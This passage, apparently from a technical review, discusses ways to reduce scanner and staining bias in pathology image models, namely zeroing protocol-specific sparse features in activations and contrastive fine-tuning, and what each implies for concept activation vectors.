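Another approach is to remove the group's signal from the activations. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used 8,141 prostate-tissue samples, each imaged under two acquisition protocols, so both images showed the same biology. They described the activations with 3,840 sparse features, found those that best distinguished the protocols, and set them to zero. They then trained a linear classifier to predict relapse using images from one protocol. Removing the features improved its predictions in other domains, though the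 best number to remove depended on the domain. The classifier's weights are much like a CAV for "relapse", but the experiment did not measure how stable their direction was, and few users will have so many paired images.

Developers can also retrain the network. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that every model tested improved on a PathoROB index, which measures how far biology rather than the hospital determines which images have similar activations. Phikon-v2's score rose from 0.47 to 0.84. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that final classifiers were more robust when their training included even a few slides with varied stains. Both results concern the network and its predictions. Retraining changes the activations, so a user would have to recompute and retest every CAV.
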